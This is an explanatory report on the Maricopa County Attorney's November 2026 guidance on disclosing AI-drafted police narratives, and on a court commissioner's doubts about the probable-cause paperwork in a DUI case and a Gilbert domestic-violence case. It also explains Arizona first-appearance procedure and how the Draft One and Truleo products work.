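# The Maricopa County Attorney's November 2026 warning to police about AI-written narratives

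## What does a court do with a police narrative in the first day after an arrest?

On 10 November 2026 the Maricopa County Attorney's Office (MCAO), which prosecutes felonies in and around Phoenix, Arizona, emailed police agencies about officers' use of generative AI to write arrest reports. Tom Van Dorn, the office's law enforcement liaison, wrote the email and included sample wording for disclosing it. The email is known mainly through *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, which the Phoenix television station ABC15 published on 24 November, based on internal records. ABC15 dates the email to two days before an arrest on 12 November.

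A short hearing follows almost every jailing in Maricopa County, and the police narrative is most of what the court has to go on. The narrative is the part of a police report in which the officer describes what happened and what he or she saw, heard and did. The products at issue in Arizona draft it using generative AI, software that produces new text from patterns learned from a very large number of examples. Around the time of the County Attorney's email, a court commissioner at one of these hearings declined to find grounds for holding a drunk-driving suspect because he could not tell how much of the narrative the software had written.

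### Who does what

Police officers make the arrest, write the report and fill in the paperwork for the court. They work for many separate agencies: city departments, the county sheriff, and the state's Department of Public Safety (DPS), whose troopers patrol the highways. MCAO runs none of these agencies. Its prosecutors receive cases from them, decide whether to file charges, and argue the cases in court.

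City prosecutors handle misdemeanors, the less serious offences, from their own city, and a case can move between their office and MCAO. After the 12 November arrest in the suburb of Gilbert, a commissioner found support for the misdemeanor charges but not for the felony, and MCAO referred the matter to Gilbert's prosecutor.

Commissioners are judicial officers of the Maricopa County Superior Court who preside over hearings, including the first one after an arrest. Arizona's rules call whoever presides at that hearing a "magistrate", and press reports often say "judge". Commissioners are independent of the police and the prosecutor, as the US Constitution requires for an arrested person to be kept in jail.

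### From the arrest to the courtroom

When an officer makes an arrest without a warrant, no judge has yet looked at the evidence. The officer takes the suspect to the county jail for booking at the Intake, Transfer, and Release building in Phoenix. Under *Rule 4.1. Procedure upon Arrest*, part of Arizona's rules of criminal procedure, the suspect must come before a magistrate within 24 hours of arrest or be released. The deadline also applies on weekends, since the same rule requires each presiding judge to make a magistrate available every day.

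In practice the hearing can come much sooner. The Maricopa County Sheriff's Office's *About the Initial Appearance Hearing* lists eight county sessions a day, three hours apart, including on holidays. Transport and booking can take two to fifteen hours before the court can schedule a hearing. An officer therefore has only hours to put the grounds for the arrest in writing. Six cities (Avondale, Chandler, Glendale, Mesa, Scottsdale and Tempe) hold their own first hearings on city charges, and Phoenix has separate sessions twice a day, so the Superior Court's commissioners do not see every arrest in the county.

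The officer writes the grounds on Form IV, the release questionnaire that police file for this hearing. White Tank Justice Court's *Release Questionnaire*, a completed example from May 2026, runs to four pages in eight lettered sections. Section A gives the time, place and charges. Section B is the probable cause statement, which the officer writes in prose. Most of the rest is boxes and short answers that bear on release: the defendant's address and job, signs of drug use or mental illness, earlier arrests, weapons, threats, injuries, any history of domestic violence, and facts suggesting that the defendant will not return to court. At the end, the officer certifies that the information is true to the best of his or her knowledge.

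In the May example, the probable cause statement is a few short paragraphs that recount what the video recordings showed and what the alleged victim told investigators, then compare those facts with the wording of the statute. The full departmental report is a separate document, and the form has only a space for its number. But AI-drafted prose can reach the court through Form IV as easily as through the full report. In the drunk-driving case, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, the trooper's statement that AI had helped came at the end of the probable cause statement.

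### What the commissioner decides

The initial appearance is the first short court hearing after an arrest. *Rule 4.2. Initial Appearance* lists what the magistrate must do there. The magistrate confirms the defendant's name and address, explains the charges and the rights to silence and to a lawyer, and appoints a lawyer if the defendant qualifies. The magistrate must also decide "whether there is probable cause for purposes of release from custody" and, if there is none, release the person immediately. Otherwise the hearing moves on to the conditions of release.

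Probable cause means enough facts for a reasonable person to believe that this suspect committed this offence. Adornetto (2023), in *Initial Appearances and Arraignments*, a set of training slides for the county's justice courts (its lower courts), summarises it as a belief that an offence occurred and that the defendant committed it. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which the prosecution must meet at trial. A commissioner can find probable cause on a thin account, and even when they think an acquittal is likely. But the account must still contain some fact for each part of the offence, and the commissioner must have some reason to believe it.

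The narrative matters again after the commissioner finds probable cause. Under *Rule 7.2. Right to Release*, most defendants are released on their own recognizance, meaning they promise to return but put up no money. The court may add conditions only if they are reasonably necessary to bring the defendant back or to protect someone from harm, and it must choose the least onerous conditions that achieve this. The state must prove the facts behind any such condition by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. Adornetto lists the weight of the evidence against the accused among the factors that Arizona law requires the court to consider when it sets a bond. So a commissioner who accepts that a narrative establishes probable cause may still treat it as weak evidence when setting bond or release conditions.

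The text of Rule 4.2 described above dates from 26 November 2025, and that of Rule 4.1 from 1 December 2025. The Rule 4.1 text was an emergency measure, and the docket entry, Arizona Supreme Court's *R-25-0045* (2025), scheduled a decision for August 2026 on whether to make it permanent. A further petition to amend Rule 4.2 followed in July 2026, according to Arizona Supreme Court's *R-26-0043 Rules 3.2, 4.2, et al, Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2026). The 2025 changes mostly concerned arrest warrants and did not change the 24-hour limit or the duty to release.

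### Why the hearing runs on paper

The requirement that a judicial officer look at the evidence comes from *Gerstein v. Pugh*, a 1975 U.S. Supreme Court decision. At the time, Florida let prosecutors charge people who had been arrested and keep them in jail until trial without a judge reviewing whether there was probable cause. The Court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable seizures. TMCEC's *Gerstein v Pugh* (2023), a summary from a Texas body that trains court staff, explains that a prosecutor's own assessment of probable cause is not enough to justify holding someone.

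At the hearing the Court required, the judge applies the same standard as for an arrest warrant request. LexPlug's *Gerstein v. Pugh*, a case summary, records that the judge may rely on hearsay and written evidence without hearing from the two sides. (Hearsay is an account of what someone said outside the courtroom, offered as proof that it is true.) Justice Stewart, writing for the concurring justices, agreed that Florida's system was unlawful but thought the majority should not have listed the protections a state could leave out. Arizona's courts quickly adopted the majority's view. In *Rockwood v. Superior Court* (1976), the Arizona Court of Appeals read *Gerstein* as approving an informal proceeding that need not include an appointed lawyer.

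*Gerstein* called for a prompt decision but set no deadline. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court set the limit at 48 hours from arrest in ordinary circumstances. Perkins and Jamieson (1995) note in *Judicial Probable Cause Determinations After County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* that weekends and holidays count towards the total. Arizona has a shorter limit of 24 hours.

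Maricopa County's practice follows the informal model. Maricopa County Superior Court's *A Journalist's Guide to Covering a Criminal Case From Arrest to Sentencing* (2025) states that the judicial officer at the initial appearance reviews law enforcement paperwork containing a narrative of the alleged crime. According to the Sheriff's Office, the court informs the suspect of the allegations and the right to a lawyer, sets release conditions and schedules the next hearing. Its account does not mention witness testimony. Adornetto's slides prompt the magistrate to check whether a prosecutor or a public defender is even present. Victims may speak, but only about release. The state's rules on release, in *Part III · Rights of Parties*, allow a court to rely on evidence that would be inadmissible at trial.

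The arresting officer usually does not testify at the initial appearance, so nobody asks how far away the officer stood or whether "unsteady" was the officer's own word. The commissioner has a few signed paragraphs and credits them because a named officer who was there vouches for them. Cross-examination at trial could bring out who composed a sentence and from what, but there is ordinarily no such opportunity at the initial appearance, so doubt about authorship can matter more at this hearing than at later, more demanding ones.

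In at least one related procedure, the same court has had judicial officers ask police for missing information. Maricopa County Clerk of the Court's *Direct Complaint Warrant Review for IA Court Judicial Officers* (2015) covers requests for arrest warrants, including warrants for people already in custody on other charges. The judicial officer checks that the police officer has sworn to the contents of Form IV. If a request concerning someone in custody doesn't show probable cause, the judicial officer asks the police officer for more information before rejecting it. Those instructions do not cover arrests without a warrant, and the text of Rule 4.2 provides for release after a finding of no probable cause, with no step for requesting more information.

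### What a finding of no probable cause does

The immediate effect is that the suspect leaves custody. The case can still continue, because often it has not yet been formally filed. The charges at an initial appearance are the ones the police have proposed. The Sheriff's Office explains that MCAO has not yet reviewed them and may decline them or send the case back to the police for more information.

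A prosecutor who wants to go ahead files a complaint, the document that formally accuses the defendant. If the defendant is still in jail, Rule 4.1 requires the prosecutor to file within 48 hours after the initial appearance, or the jail must release the defendant. (*McLaughlin* sets a separate 48-hour limit on the wait for a judge, which runs from the arrest.) If the commissioner has already released the suspect, the prosecutor can still file. Under *Part II · Preliminary Proceedings*, a magistrate must proceed to a summons or a warrant if a prosecutor signed the complaint, but a complaint without that signature fails if the magistrate finds no probable cause. A summons, which orders the defendant to come to court, is the preferred choice when the defendant is out of custody and likely to appear.

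Police arrested the driver in the drunk-driving case on 29 October. *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, an ABC News story by Pereira and Watts, reports that the commissioner added that his order did not prevent the case from going forward later. Justice court records that ABC15 consulted show that the driver faced charges after his release, with an arraignment (the hearing at which a defendant answers the charges) set for 12 November. Because of the finding, the state lost its hold on the suspect for about two weeks. That loss matters when a suspect is dangerous or likely to disappear, and Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI to write police report* relays a local report that the driver did not attend the arraignment.

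### Where the narrative goes next

Before a felony case can proceed to trial, it needs another finding of probable cause, either from a magistrate at a preliminary hearing or from a grand jury. *Rule 5.1. Right to a Preliminary Hearing; Waiver; Continuance* requires the hearing to begin within 10 days of the initial appearance if the defendant is in custody and within 20 days if not. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears the prosecution's evidence in the defendant's absence and can issue an indictment. Many Maricopa County felonies take this route, according to the Superior Court's guide. In neighbouring Pima County, the panel has sixteen members and hears from police officers and other witnesses as well as a prosecutor, according to the Pima County Superior Court. If a magistrate there finds no probable cause at a preliminary hearing, the charges are dismissed, which is a more serious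 consequence than the same finding has on the first day.

Prosecutors use the police report when they choose the charges, and both sides have it when they discuss a plea, which MCAO may offer at any point before trial. According to the Superior Court's guide, roughly 2% of cases in the county go to trial. In nearly all the rest, no jury hears the officer testify and answer questions about the report.

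## What did the Maricopa County Attorney's Office tell police?

Two parts of Tom Van Dorn's 10 November email to police agencies are public. He wrote that MCAO had no definitive answer on what judges were looking for when officers disclose their use of AI, then gave a sample disclosure. ABC15 printed the sample in full but only paraphrased the first part, so its exact wording is unknown.

ABC15 has not said whose internal records it obtained or how. Its 24 November story, published two weeks after Van Dorn sent the email, describes the recipients only as "different law enforcement agencies". The Phoenix Focal, a local news site, published *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) the next day. That article states the email's date outright, which ABC15 does not, but it adds no new text and seems to rest on ABC15's reporting.

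### No definitive answer

MCAO had very little information about what the county's courts want from a police report written with AI, though police would expect it to know because its prosecutors argue cases there. The only relevant order known to predate the email is the drunk-driving (DUI) decision, in which Commissioner Daniel Fenzel wrote that he lacked information about "the nature and extent" of the software's contribution. He did not say what wording would have satisfied him.

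It is also unclear how many judicial officers shared his concern. Gilbert's police department told ABC15 that it knew of no other Superior Court commissioner making such findings or raising the issue. Van Dorn may therefore have been anticipating one commissioner's view, or he may have expected others to follow. Bryan Schwartz, who teaches law at the University of Arizona, told the station that police departments and courtrooms are using AI inconsistently, and that police, lawyers and judges all need guidelines for this kind of evidence.

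### The sample disclosure

The sample has a heading, "Artificial Intelligence Assistance Disclosure", and five sentences written for the officer to adopt as his or her own.

In the first sentence, the officer states that he or she used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid", for help with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. An editor gives this kind of help with a text that someone else has already written. Whether the statement fairly describes software that produces the first draft depends on how the product works, and the word "solely" rules out any other use.

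The officer next states that all the facts and investigative findings "were provided by me and derived from my investigation". An investigation can include more than the officer saw first-hand, such as a victim's account or the contents of a video. The officer relied on both in the May 2026 example of Form IV, the release questionnaire. The state trooper in the DUI case had signed a narrower statement, which attributed the content to "the officer's own observations and recollections".

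In the third sentence, the officer states that the software did not "independently establish facts", decide whether there was probable cause or reach the investigation's conclusions. Probable cause here must mean the officer's own judgement that there were grounds for an arrest, since the commissioner makes a separate decision later. Because of the word "independently", an officer could arguably sign this sentence even if a fact first appeared in the software's draft, as long as the officer had then confirmed it.

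In the fourth sentence, the officer states that they personally reviewed the final report and verified that it is accurate, complete and consistent with the underlying information. Completeness is hard to vouch for because the officer must answer for what the narrative leaves out as well as what it contains. The sentence does not specify whether the officer should check the report against memory, notes or the body-camera recording.

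At least one agency, the trooper's employer DPS, already had a more specific rule. Raul Garcia, a DPS representative, described it in ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). A trooper must check the draft against the body-camera recording and any other evidence, confirm details such as who did what, where and when, and fix any mistakes before submitting the report. A supervisor must then review it before it enters the official record.

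Finally, the officer accepts full responsibility for the report's contents. DPS policy already required this; Garcia said the trooper remains the author and is responsible for the report's accuracy and completeness.

The sample differs from the disclosures that Arizona officers were already using. The DPS trooper named Truleo and the Gilbert officer named Draft One, but MCAO's text names no product and has no blank for one. Both officers also described their reports as "generated" with the software, a word the sample does not use. Unlike the sample, neither officer's disclosure denied that AI had a part in determining probable cause or expressly accepted full responsibility. The Gilbert officer acknowledged reviewing the report in detail and making any necessary edits, which the trooper's disclosure did not mention.

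MCAO's text is also the same for every case. It has no place for the officer to identify which passages the software wrote, describe what went into it, or attach the original draft. Van Dorn offered the wording as an example, so an agency could add those details. But an officer who pasted it in unchanged would make the same claims about a report AI had lightly tidied as about one AI had drafted from the start.

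If the disclosure is in the probable cause statement, as the trooper's was, the officer's certification at the end of Form IV presumably covers it too. An officer who had not done the checking would then be certifying something untrue about how he or she prepared the report, even if the facts of the arrest were correct.

### A warning or advice?

ABC15 used "warns" in its headline and described the office as "expressing concern" in the story, while The Phoenix Focal called the same email "guidance". The published part of the email fits "guidance" better. Van Dorn assumes that officers will keep using AI and offers them a way to describe that use in court papers. He does not tell agencies to stop using it, threaten to reject reports written with it, set a deadline, or require anyone to adopt the sample. Some prosecutors elsewhere have been much stricter.

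The headline's "warns" would be accurate if Van Dorn told agencies that commissioners might release suspects over AI-written narratives. Van Dorn may have done so in the part that ABC15 did not publish.

An email from a liaison does not have the force of law, whatever the rest of it says. Arizona's legislature enacts statutes, and the state's Supreme Court adopts the rules of criminal procedure. MCAO can do neither, and it cannot bind the commissioners, who could read the sample disclosure and find it inadequate. But a police department that wants the office to prosecute its felony cases has good reason to take the office's suggestions seriously.

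The Arizona Supreme Court has asked its steering committee on AI to propose any rules or orders that judicial officers need and to report on its progress by 1 March 2027, according to ABC15's first story on the DUI order. The request concerns standards for the responsible use of AI and public trust that it "has not replaced human decision-making". That language seems aimed at judges' own use of AI. The committee could also consider police narratives, but the published request does not mention them.

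### The order of events

The table covers the weeks from the DUI arrest to the publication of the email, and its dates show what Van Dorn could have been responding to. Two of the dates are inferred from Arizona's rule that an initial court appearance must take place within 24 hours of arrest.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October | A DPS trooper arrests a driver on Interstate 10 in Phoenix, after seeing him speeding at about 12:33 a.m. |
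| 29 or 30 October (inferred) | Fenzel finds no probable cause at the initial appearance and releases the driver. |
| 10 November | Van Dorn emails police agencies. |
| 12 November | Gilbert police answer a domestic disturbance call just after 9 a.m. and arrest a woman. The DUI driver's arraignment is set for the same day. ABC15 publishes its first story on the DUI order. |
| 12 or 13 November (inferred) | Fenzel rules in the Gilbert case. |
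| 24 November | ABC15 reports the email. |

Press accounts do not quite agree on the date of the DUI order. On 24 November, ABC15 reported that the driver was released "earlier this month". But ABC News reports that Fenzel made the decision at the driver's initial hearing, which should have taken place by the early hours of 30 October under the 24-hour limit. An early date also fits the later course of the case, since by 12 November the driver had left custody, faced charges and had an arraignment scheduled. The order therefore very likely came before the email, probably by eleven or twelve days.

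The email predates the arrest in the Gilbert case, so the ruling in that case cannot have prompted it. The Phoenix Focal wrongly says that the guidance "follows" both of Fenzel's decisions.

That leaves the DUI order as the most likely reason for the email, but this is an inference. Fenzel had just found a disclosure inadequate when Van Dorn wrote about what judges want disclosures to contain, yet the published part of the email does not mention the case. Police use of the software was also growing, which could have led agencies to ask MCAO for advice even without the order. Gilbert had used Draft One since the autumn of 2025, and ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) reports that Phoenix began a 90-day trial of the same product on 1 October. Van Dorn's admission would make sense as a reply to a question from police, but nothing published shows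 that anyone had asked one.

News coverage of the DUI order is a less likely cause, since ABC15's first story on it appeared two days after the email. The email itself then stayed out of the news for another twelve days. When Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, covered the case for the American Bar Association's magazine on 16 November, the article did not mention it. (Henderson also mistakes the driver's 12 November arraignment for a trial date.)

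The timing also limits what the Gilbert case can show about MCAO's sample disclosure. The arrest came two days after the email, and the officer's disclosure did not use the sample's wording. Gilbert may not have been among the recipients, or the text may not have reached patrol officers in time. Fenzel's complaint in that case of "limited information" about the extent of AI use was therefore a response to different wording. No court is yet known to have ruled on a narrative containing MCAO's disclosure.

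### What is still not public

As of early December 2026, neither the full email nor a list of its recipients was public, so it is unknown whether Van Dorn discussed the DUI order or whether he wanted the disclosure in Form IV, the full departmental report, or both. He may also have given agencies instructions that ABC15 did not report, such as to keep the original draft or to tell prosecutors which product an officer had used.

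ABC15's story includes no comment from MCAO, and no public statement from the office about the email has surfaced since. It is unclear whether Van Dorn was sharing settled office policy or a first attempt for agencies to try. The office may also have revised the sample after the Gilbert ruling, in which the same commissioner again found too little information about the software's role.

No police agency has publicly confirmed that it received the email or adopted the wording. In a long statement to ABC15 for its 24 November story, Gilbert's police department said that an officer must verify the information in a report and a supervisor must then approve it for content and accuracy. The statement includes nothing about Van Dorn's email or any plan to change the department's disclosure. Garcia described DPS policy before the email became public, and the DPS spokesman declined to discuss the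 DUI case.

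## Why did a court commissioner question AI-assisted narratives?

In two cases about two weeks apart, Commissioner Daniel Fenzel could not tell from the arrest paperwork how much of the officer's account generative AI had written. In the DUI case, he declined to find probable cause and released the driver. In the Gilbert case, he found probable cause for two misdemeanors but gave the evidence less weight because of the AI, and he rejected a felony charge for a separate reason.

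### The trooper's report

The DUI narrative described a strong case, apart from its last few lines. According to ABC15, the trooper reported seeing a Dodge Charger travel at over 100 mph in a 65 mph zone, fail to keep to its lane and drive on the left median shoulder. After stopping the car, the trooper smelled alcohol on the driver's breath and saw that his eyes were bloodshot, red and watery.

The trooper then gave the driver a horizontal gaze nystagmus test. In this test, an officer watches the suspect's eyes follow a moving object and looks for involuntary jerking, which alcohol makes more pronounced. The trooper reported all six possible cues. The driver declined a preliminary breath test, and an inventory of the car found several open containers on the passenger floorboard. The trooper arrested him for DUI, exceeding the speed limit by more than 20 mph and having an open container in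 a vehicle.

The narrative ended with a three-sentence disclosure, in capital letters, that the report "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI", that the content "reflects the officer's own observations and recollections", and that "all facts and statements are based solely on the officer's account".

### Why Fenzel found no probable cause

Fenzel gave his reasons at the hearing and in a written release order, and they depend on the word "based". If the narrative was based on the trooper's account, then the account was separate from the text that software had helped to make from it. The court had only the text, and Fenzel noted in the order that the "original account" was "not included".

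If the commissioner had had the original account, he could have compared it with the AI-assisted narrative to see what the software had changed or added. A description of the software's role might also have helped, since he wrote that he lacked "further information" about it. Without either, he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether an AI had written the factual allegations "in whole or in part", so he could not determine probable cause "at this time".

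Fenzel objected to a gap in the paperwork, and "at this time" suggests that the state could have filled it. He did not find that any allegation was false or that Truleo had invented anything, nor did he bar officers from using AI.

As examples of allegations that an AI might have written, Fenzel's order listed the officer's observations and the "signature of affiant officer" (an affiant is someone who swears to a written statement). It is unclear why he included the signature, since nothing published suggests that the software signed the report. He may have meant only that he could not tell what the trooper was vouching for by signing. If he doubted the signature itself, his concern was much more serious, and a statement about how the report was drafted would not easily resolve it.

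Fenzel could have read the disclosure more generously, because the word "solely" in its third sentence amounts to an assurance that the software added no facts of its own. But the disclosure included no statement that anyone had checked the finished text against the trooper's memory or a recording. It also referred to "the officer" in the third person, so a reader could not tell whether the trooper had written it or whether it was standard wording used on every such report, and the assurance therefore does little to settle the question about authorship.

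### What happened to the DUI case

Fenzel decided only that the state could not hold the driver on the charges the police had proposed, and the driver later faced charges in justice court. Some coverage wrongly reported that Fenzel had ended the prosecution. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026) states that he "dismissed" the charges, but also reports that the driver still faces charges of DUI, speeding and possession of an open container.

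Whether the driver attended his arraignment on 12 November is less certain. Three outlets report that he did not, but they do not agree on where the information came from:

- The Phoenix Focal cites court records.
- Hindustan Times credits Arizona's Family, a Phoenix television news outlet.
- Henderson credits ABC15, whose story on the order mentions only that the court had scheduled the hearing.

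The Phoenix Focal also cites Arizona's Family elsewhere in its article, so all three reports may have relied on that outlet. The claim is plausible, but none of the three explains why the defendant was absent or how the court responded. A defendant who is out of custody may miss a hearing because he never received the summons.

If he did stay away, critics of the order could blame the release for his absence. That would be weak evidence against the order, because he might well have been free on 12 November even if Fenzel had found probable cause, although he would have had to promise to return and might have faced conditions.

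### The Gilbert arrest

The second case began with a family dispute. Gilbert police told ABC15 in a statement that officers answered a call about a woman allegedly armed with a knife and found her outside the home. Family members told them she had damaged property inside, and one said she had picked up a knife and held it in front of their face. The family then allegedly locked themselves in a room and waited for the police.

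Officers arrested her on domestic violence charges of felony aggravated assault, misdemeanor disorderly conduct and misdemeanor criminal damage. The department said officers learned of the alleged assault by interviewing the family, so the narrative had to rely on what relatives told them.

The Gilbert officer's disclosure read, "I acknowledge this report was generated using Draft One by Axon." The officer also acknowledged reviewing the report in detail and making any necessary edits, and stated that they believed it was "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events".

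Fenzel made two findings about this narrative, for different reasons.

The felony failed because Fenzel found too little information in the narrative on whether the alleged victim had a reasonable apprehension of imminent physical injury, meaning a reasonable fear of being hurt there and then. He pointed out that, according to the narrative, there were no specific threats and the woman did not move toward the alleged victim. For this finding, he took the narrative as it stood and compared it with what the offence requires, so he could have reached the same result if the officer had written it without AI.

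Fenzel raised the use of AI when he considered the two misdemeanors. He found probable cause for both but wrote that "the weight of evidence is limited" because he had little information about how much generative AI had contributed to the narrative.

Some news coverage could lead readers to confuse these findings. The Phoenix Focal wrote on 25 November that the commissioner had "cited insufficient information about AI's role" in both cases, but omitted the separate ground for rejecting the felony. ABC15 explained that ground correctly, but introduced the DUI case by saying this was not the first time the commissioner had found no probable cause, which could suggest that his reason was the same both times.

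The department told the press about a knife held in front of someone's face and a family behind a locked door, details that both suggest fear. It is not public whether the Form IV Fenzel had included them. If it did, he applied a demanding standard for a first hearing when he ruled on the felony. If it didn't, the narrative left out the facts most needed to support the felony charge, and only the original draft could show whether the officer or the software was responsible.

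MCAO then referred the charges to the Gilbert Prosecutor's Office, a natural step once only misdemeanors remained. Despite Fenzel's finding, MCAO could still file the felony charge later with a fuller account. The department did not say whether MCAO had considered doing so or what the Gilbert prosecutor had decided.

### Why the two orders differ

Fenzel's reasoning in the DUI case, if applied strictly, would also have led him to reject the Gilbert misdemeanor charges. There too, an officer stated that software had generated the report, and Fenzel did not know how much it had contributed. If that uncertainty prevents a court from weighing the allegations, it should do so regardless of the charge. But he weighed the allegations in Gilbert and found them sufficient.

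The published parts of the two orders do not explain the change. The Gilbert disclosure may have made the difference, since that officer had personally vouched for reviewing and editing the text. The family may also have mattered because several people had given accounts that the police could check, whereas the DUI narrative seems to have rested on one trooper's observations. Or Fenzel's position may simply have softened in the two weeks between the cases.

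Even under the milder position, doubts about authorship could lead to easier release terms when the charges stand. Neither ABC15 nor the Gilbert police reported what terms Fenzel set.

### The case for his approach

When the officer isn't there to question, a commissioner can trust a narrative only as far as the person behind it. "I smelled alcohol" is evidence because it reports what someone standing beside the car smelled. If a program supplied the sentence and the trooper missed it while reading the draft, nobody has reported smelling anything. Fenzel had only the written narrative, and its wording would be the same in both cases.

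The difficulty is worse in the DUI case because the alleged observations, alcohol on the breath and bloodshot, watery eyes, are standard in drunk-driving reports. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, so it could add such details to an account of a late-night traffic stop without anyone finding them out of place. There is no evidence that Truleo did this, but no one, including Fenzel, could have ruled it out from the narrative alone.

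Reading a report more closely would not necessarily show which parts came from the AI and which from the officer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, investigated Draft One, the product used in Gilbert, and found that it is often impossible to tell. Techdirt published the findings, which do not cover Truleo.

Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the police report is often the only official record of an incident. An error that nobody notices at the first hearing can therefore affect everything that follows, not just whether someone spends a night in jail. A commissioner who asks about authorship on the first day does so while the officer's memory is fresh. Bryan Schwartz of the University of Arizona similarly told ABC15 that the main concern was reliability and that a report should contain exactly what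 the officer saw.

Judge Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, had already written that immigration agents' use of ChatGPT for use-of-force reports undermined their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" (Fortune, 2025). Ellis had body-camera video and had seen an agent ask ChatGPT for a narrative, whereas Fenzel had no comparable evidence that anything in the trooper's report was wrong.

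### The case against it

The most direct objection is that the trooper signed the report, and the certification on Form IV makes the statement the trooper's own, whoever or whatever drafted it. Courts accept this with affidavits, which lawyers routinely write for witnesses to sign, and a judge does not normally ask to see the witness's original words.

Sean Harrington, who directs the AI and Legal Technology Lab at Arizona State University's law school, said of the DUI order, "It didn't really seem to hold water to me," The Phoenix Focal reported. He argued that no rule stops an officer from using AI to draft a probable cause statement, and that officers remain responsible for the facts they put in it. He added that Arizona has generally evaluated whether the facts are reliable and avoided blanket bans.

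Fenzel could accept most of this. He imposed no ban, and his complaint was that he could not evaluate reliability. The disagreement is over how much an officer's signature proves. It is good evidence that the officer accepts the text as true, but weaker evidence that the officer remembers each detail independently, because a person who reads a fluent and mostly correct draft may come to accept the rest of it. Neither Fenzel nor Harrington offered evidence of how often that happens with police reports.

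The rules on hearsay also count against the order. It seems odd to accept an officer's summary of what a victim said but reject a trooper's own observations because software helped word them. A defender of Fenzel could reply that hearsay still begins with a person who perceived something, and that the court knows who that person is and can consider how they knew it. A detail added by a language model would not come from such a person. This reply works only if the software added something, which nobody has shown in the DUI case.

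The low standard of proof also leaves room for a good deal of doubt. Even if Fenzel had ignored the smell of alcohol and the bloodshot eyes as details that software might supply, he would still have had a speed of over 100 mph, driving on the shoulder, six cues out of six, a refused breath test and open containers on the floor. For all of these to be false, the software would have had to invent several specific facts and the trooper would have had to sign them without noticing, which is possible but unlikely. For the speeding charge, only one of the facts needed to be true.

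The hardest objection to answer is that Fenzel had reason to trust the narrative somewhat less, but in the DUI case he disregarded it entirely. The Gilbert order is easier to defend because he gave the evidence less weight and then asked whether enough remained.

His approach may also discourage officers from disclosing their use of AI. In both cases he learned about the AI because the officer's paperwork disclosed it. A trooper who had used the same software but left out the last three sentences would probably have obtained a finding of probable cause. If other commissioners followed the DUI order, officers would have a reason to disclose less unless a law or departmental policy required them to. The published parts of the orders do not address this.

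### How far the orders reach

Neither order binds another court. Lower courts must follow rulings from appellate courts, in this case the Arizona Court of Appeals and the Arizona Supreme Court. A commissioner sits at trial level and decides only the case at hand. Another commissioner who receives a narrative with an identical Truleo disclosure may find Fenzel's reasoning persuasive or ignore it, and the justice court that now has the DUI charges can assess the trooper's report for itself.

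Cases like these seem unlikely to lead to an appeal that settles the question. When a commissioner releases a suspect at the first hearing, prosecutors can file charges more quickly than they can appeal, so they have little reason to contest the order. A defendant is more likely to bring the issue to a higher court, for instance by challenging a conviction or detention that rested on an AI-drafted narrative.

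Fenzel may be the only commissioner with this concern so far. Gilbert's police department said it knew of no other commissioner raising it. The department has an interest in presenting the issue as one person's view, but its remark has some basis, because it had been using Draft One for about a year and its officers had presumably filed many AI-assisted narratives before this one.

The department's knowledge is limited, however. It did not say whether its earlier narratives carried the same disclosure, and without one a commissioner would have had no reason to raise the matter. It also might not know about cases from other agencies. And if a commissioner gave an AI-assisted narrative less weight when setting bond but didn't mention this in the order, the police would see no sign of it.

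## How do Draft One and Truleo write a narrative, and who in Arizona uses them?

Draft One, which the Gilbert officer used, works mainly from the audio of a body-camera recording, so a fact in the narrative can come from anyone within range of the microphone. Truleo, which the state trooper used, works mainly from notes that an officer dictates, so the facts normally come from the officer. Both products use a language model to write the sentences.

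### How Draft One works

Axon, the Arizona company that makes the Taser and leads the US market for police body cameras, released Draft One in April 2024. According to Mother Jones (2025), Draft One uses a customised version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which Axon says it has adjusted to produce fewer made-up details. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes in detail how the product writes a narrative.

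When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio to Axon Evidence, the company's online evidence store, where software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can open Draft One and choose one or more recordings to draft from. Officers can normally use only the recordings assigned to them, but an agency can let them use any recording they have permission to see. Axon's *Draft One Product Card* lists other officers' footage among the material a single draft can use. Drafts are in the first person by default, so an officer may sign an "I" narrative based partly on a colleague's recording.

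The officer then enters the type of incident, how serious any charge is and whether anyone was arrested, and picks a length, from about 200 words to 600–800.

Before the model writes anything, the officer can add details. The May 2026 revision of the guide describes a new feature for this step, which analyses the transcripts and suggests what the officer might want to fill in. The officer can type or speak the answers in rough form, and the model works them into the narrative. An agency can also let officers skip the recording and generate a draft entirely from what they say or type. If the agency uses Axon's records system, the model also draws on whatever the officer has already entered in the report's other fields.

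The draft contains placeholders marked "INSERT" where the recording lacked necessary information. The officer can discard the draft or move it into an editor, where they can compare it with the transcript and video. After filling the gaps and making corrections, the officer types their name under a statement vouching for the report. They then submit the report to a supervisor or copy its text into the agency's separate records system.

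Draft One writes from a transcript of the audio and does not use the video images. In January 2025 the COPS Office, a branch of the US Justice Department that supports community policing, wrote that neither Draft One nor Truleo could interpret the visual content of a video. Axon's 2026 guide still describes drafting from the transcript and warns officers that the software cannot include anything that was not said aloud. In a drunk-driving stop, a draft made only from the transcript would omit the smell of alcohol, the bloodshot eyes and the results of the eye test unless the officer mentioned them aloud during the stop.

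Axon therefore advises officers to say aloud what they see and decide, repeat back what people tell them, and ask more questions. The officer's own commentary thus becomes part of the recording. Stephen Redfearn, the police chief of Boulder, Colorado, told the COPS Office that if an officer says "he appears to be drunk", the footage will either support or undercut the remark. Footage can show whether someone staggered, but it can't confirm that an officer smelled alcohol.

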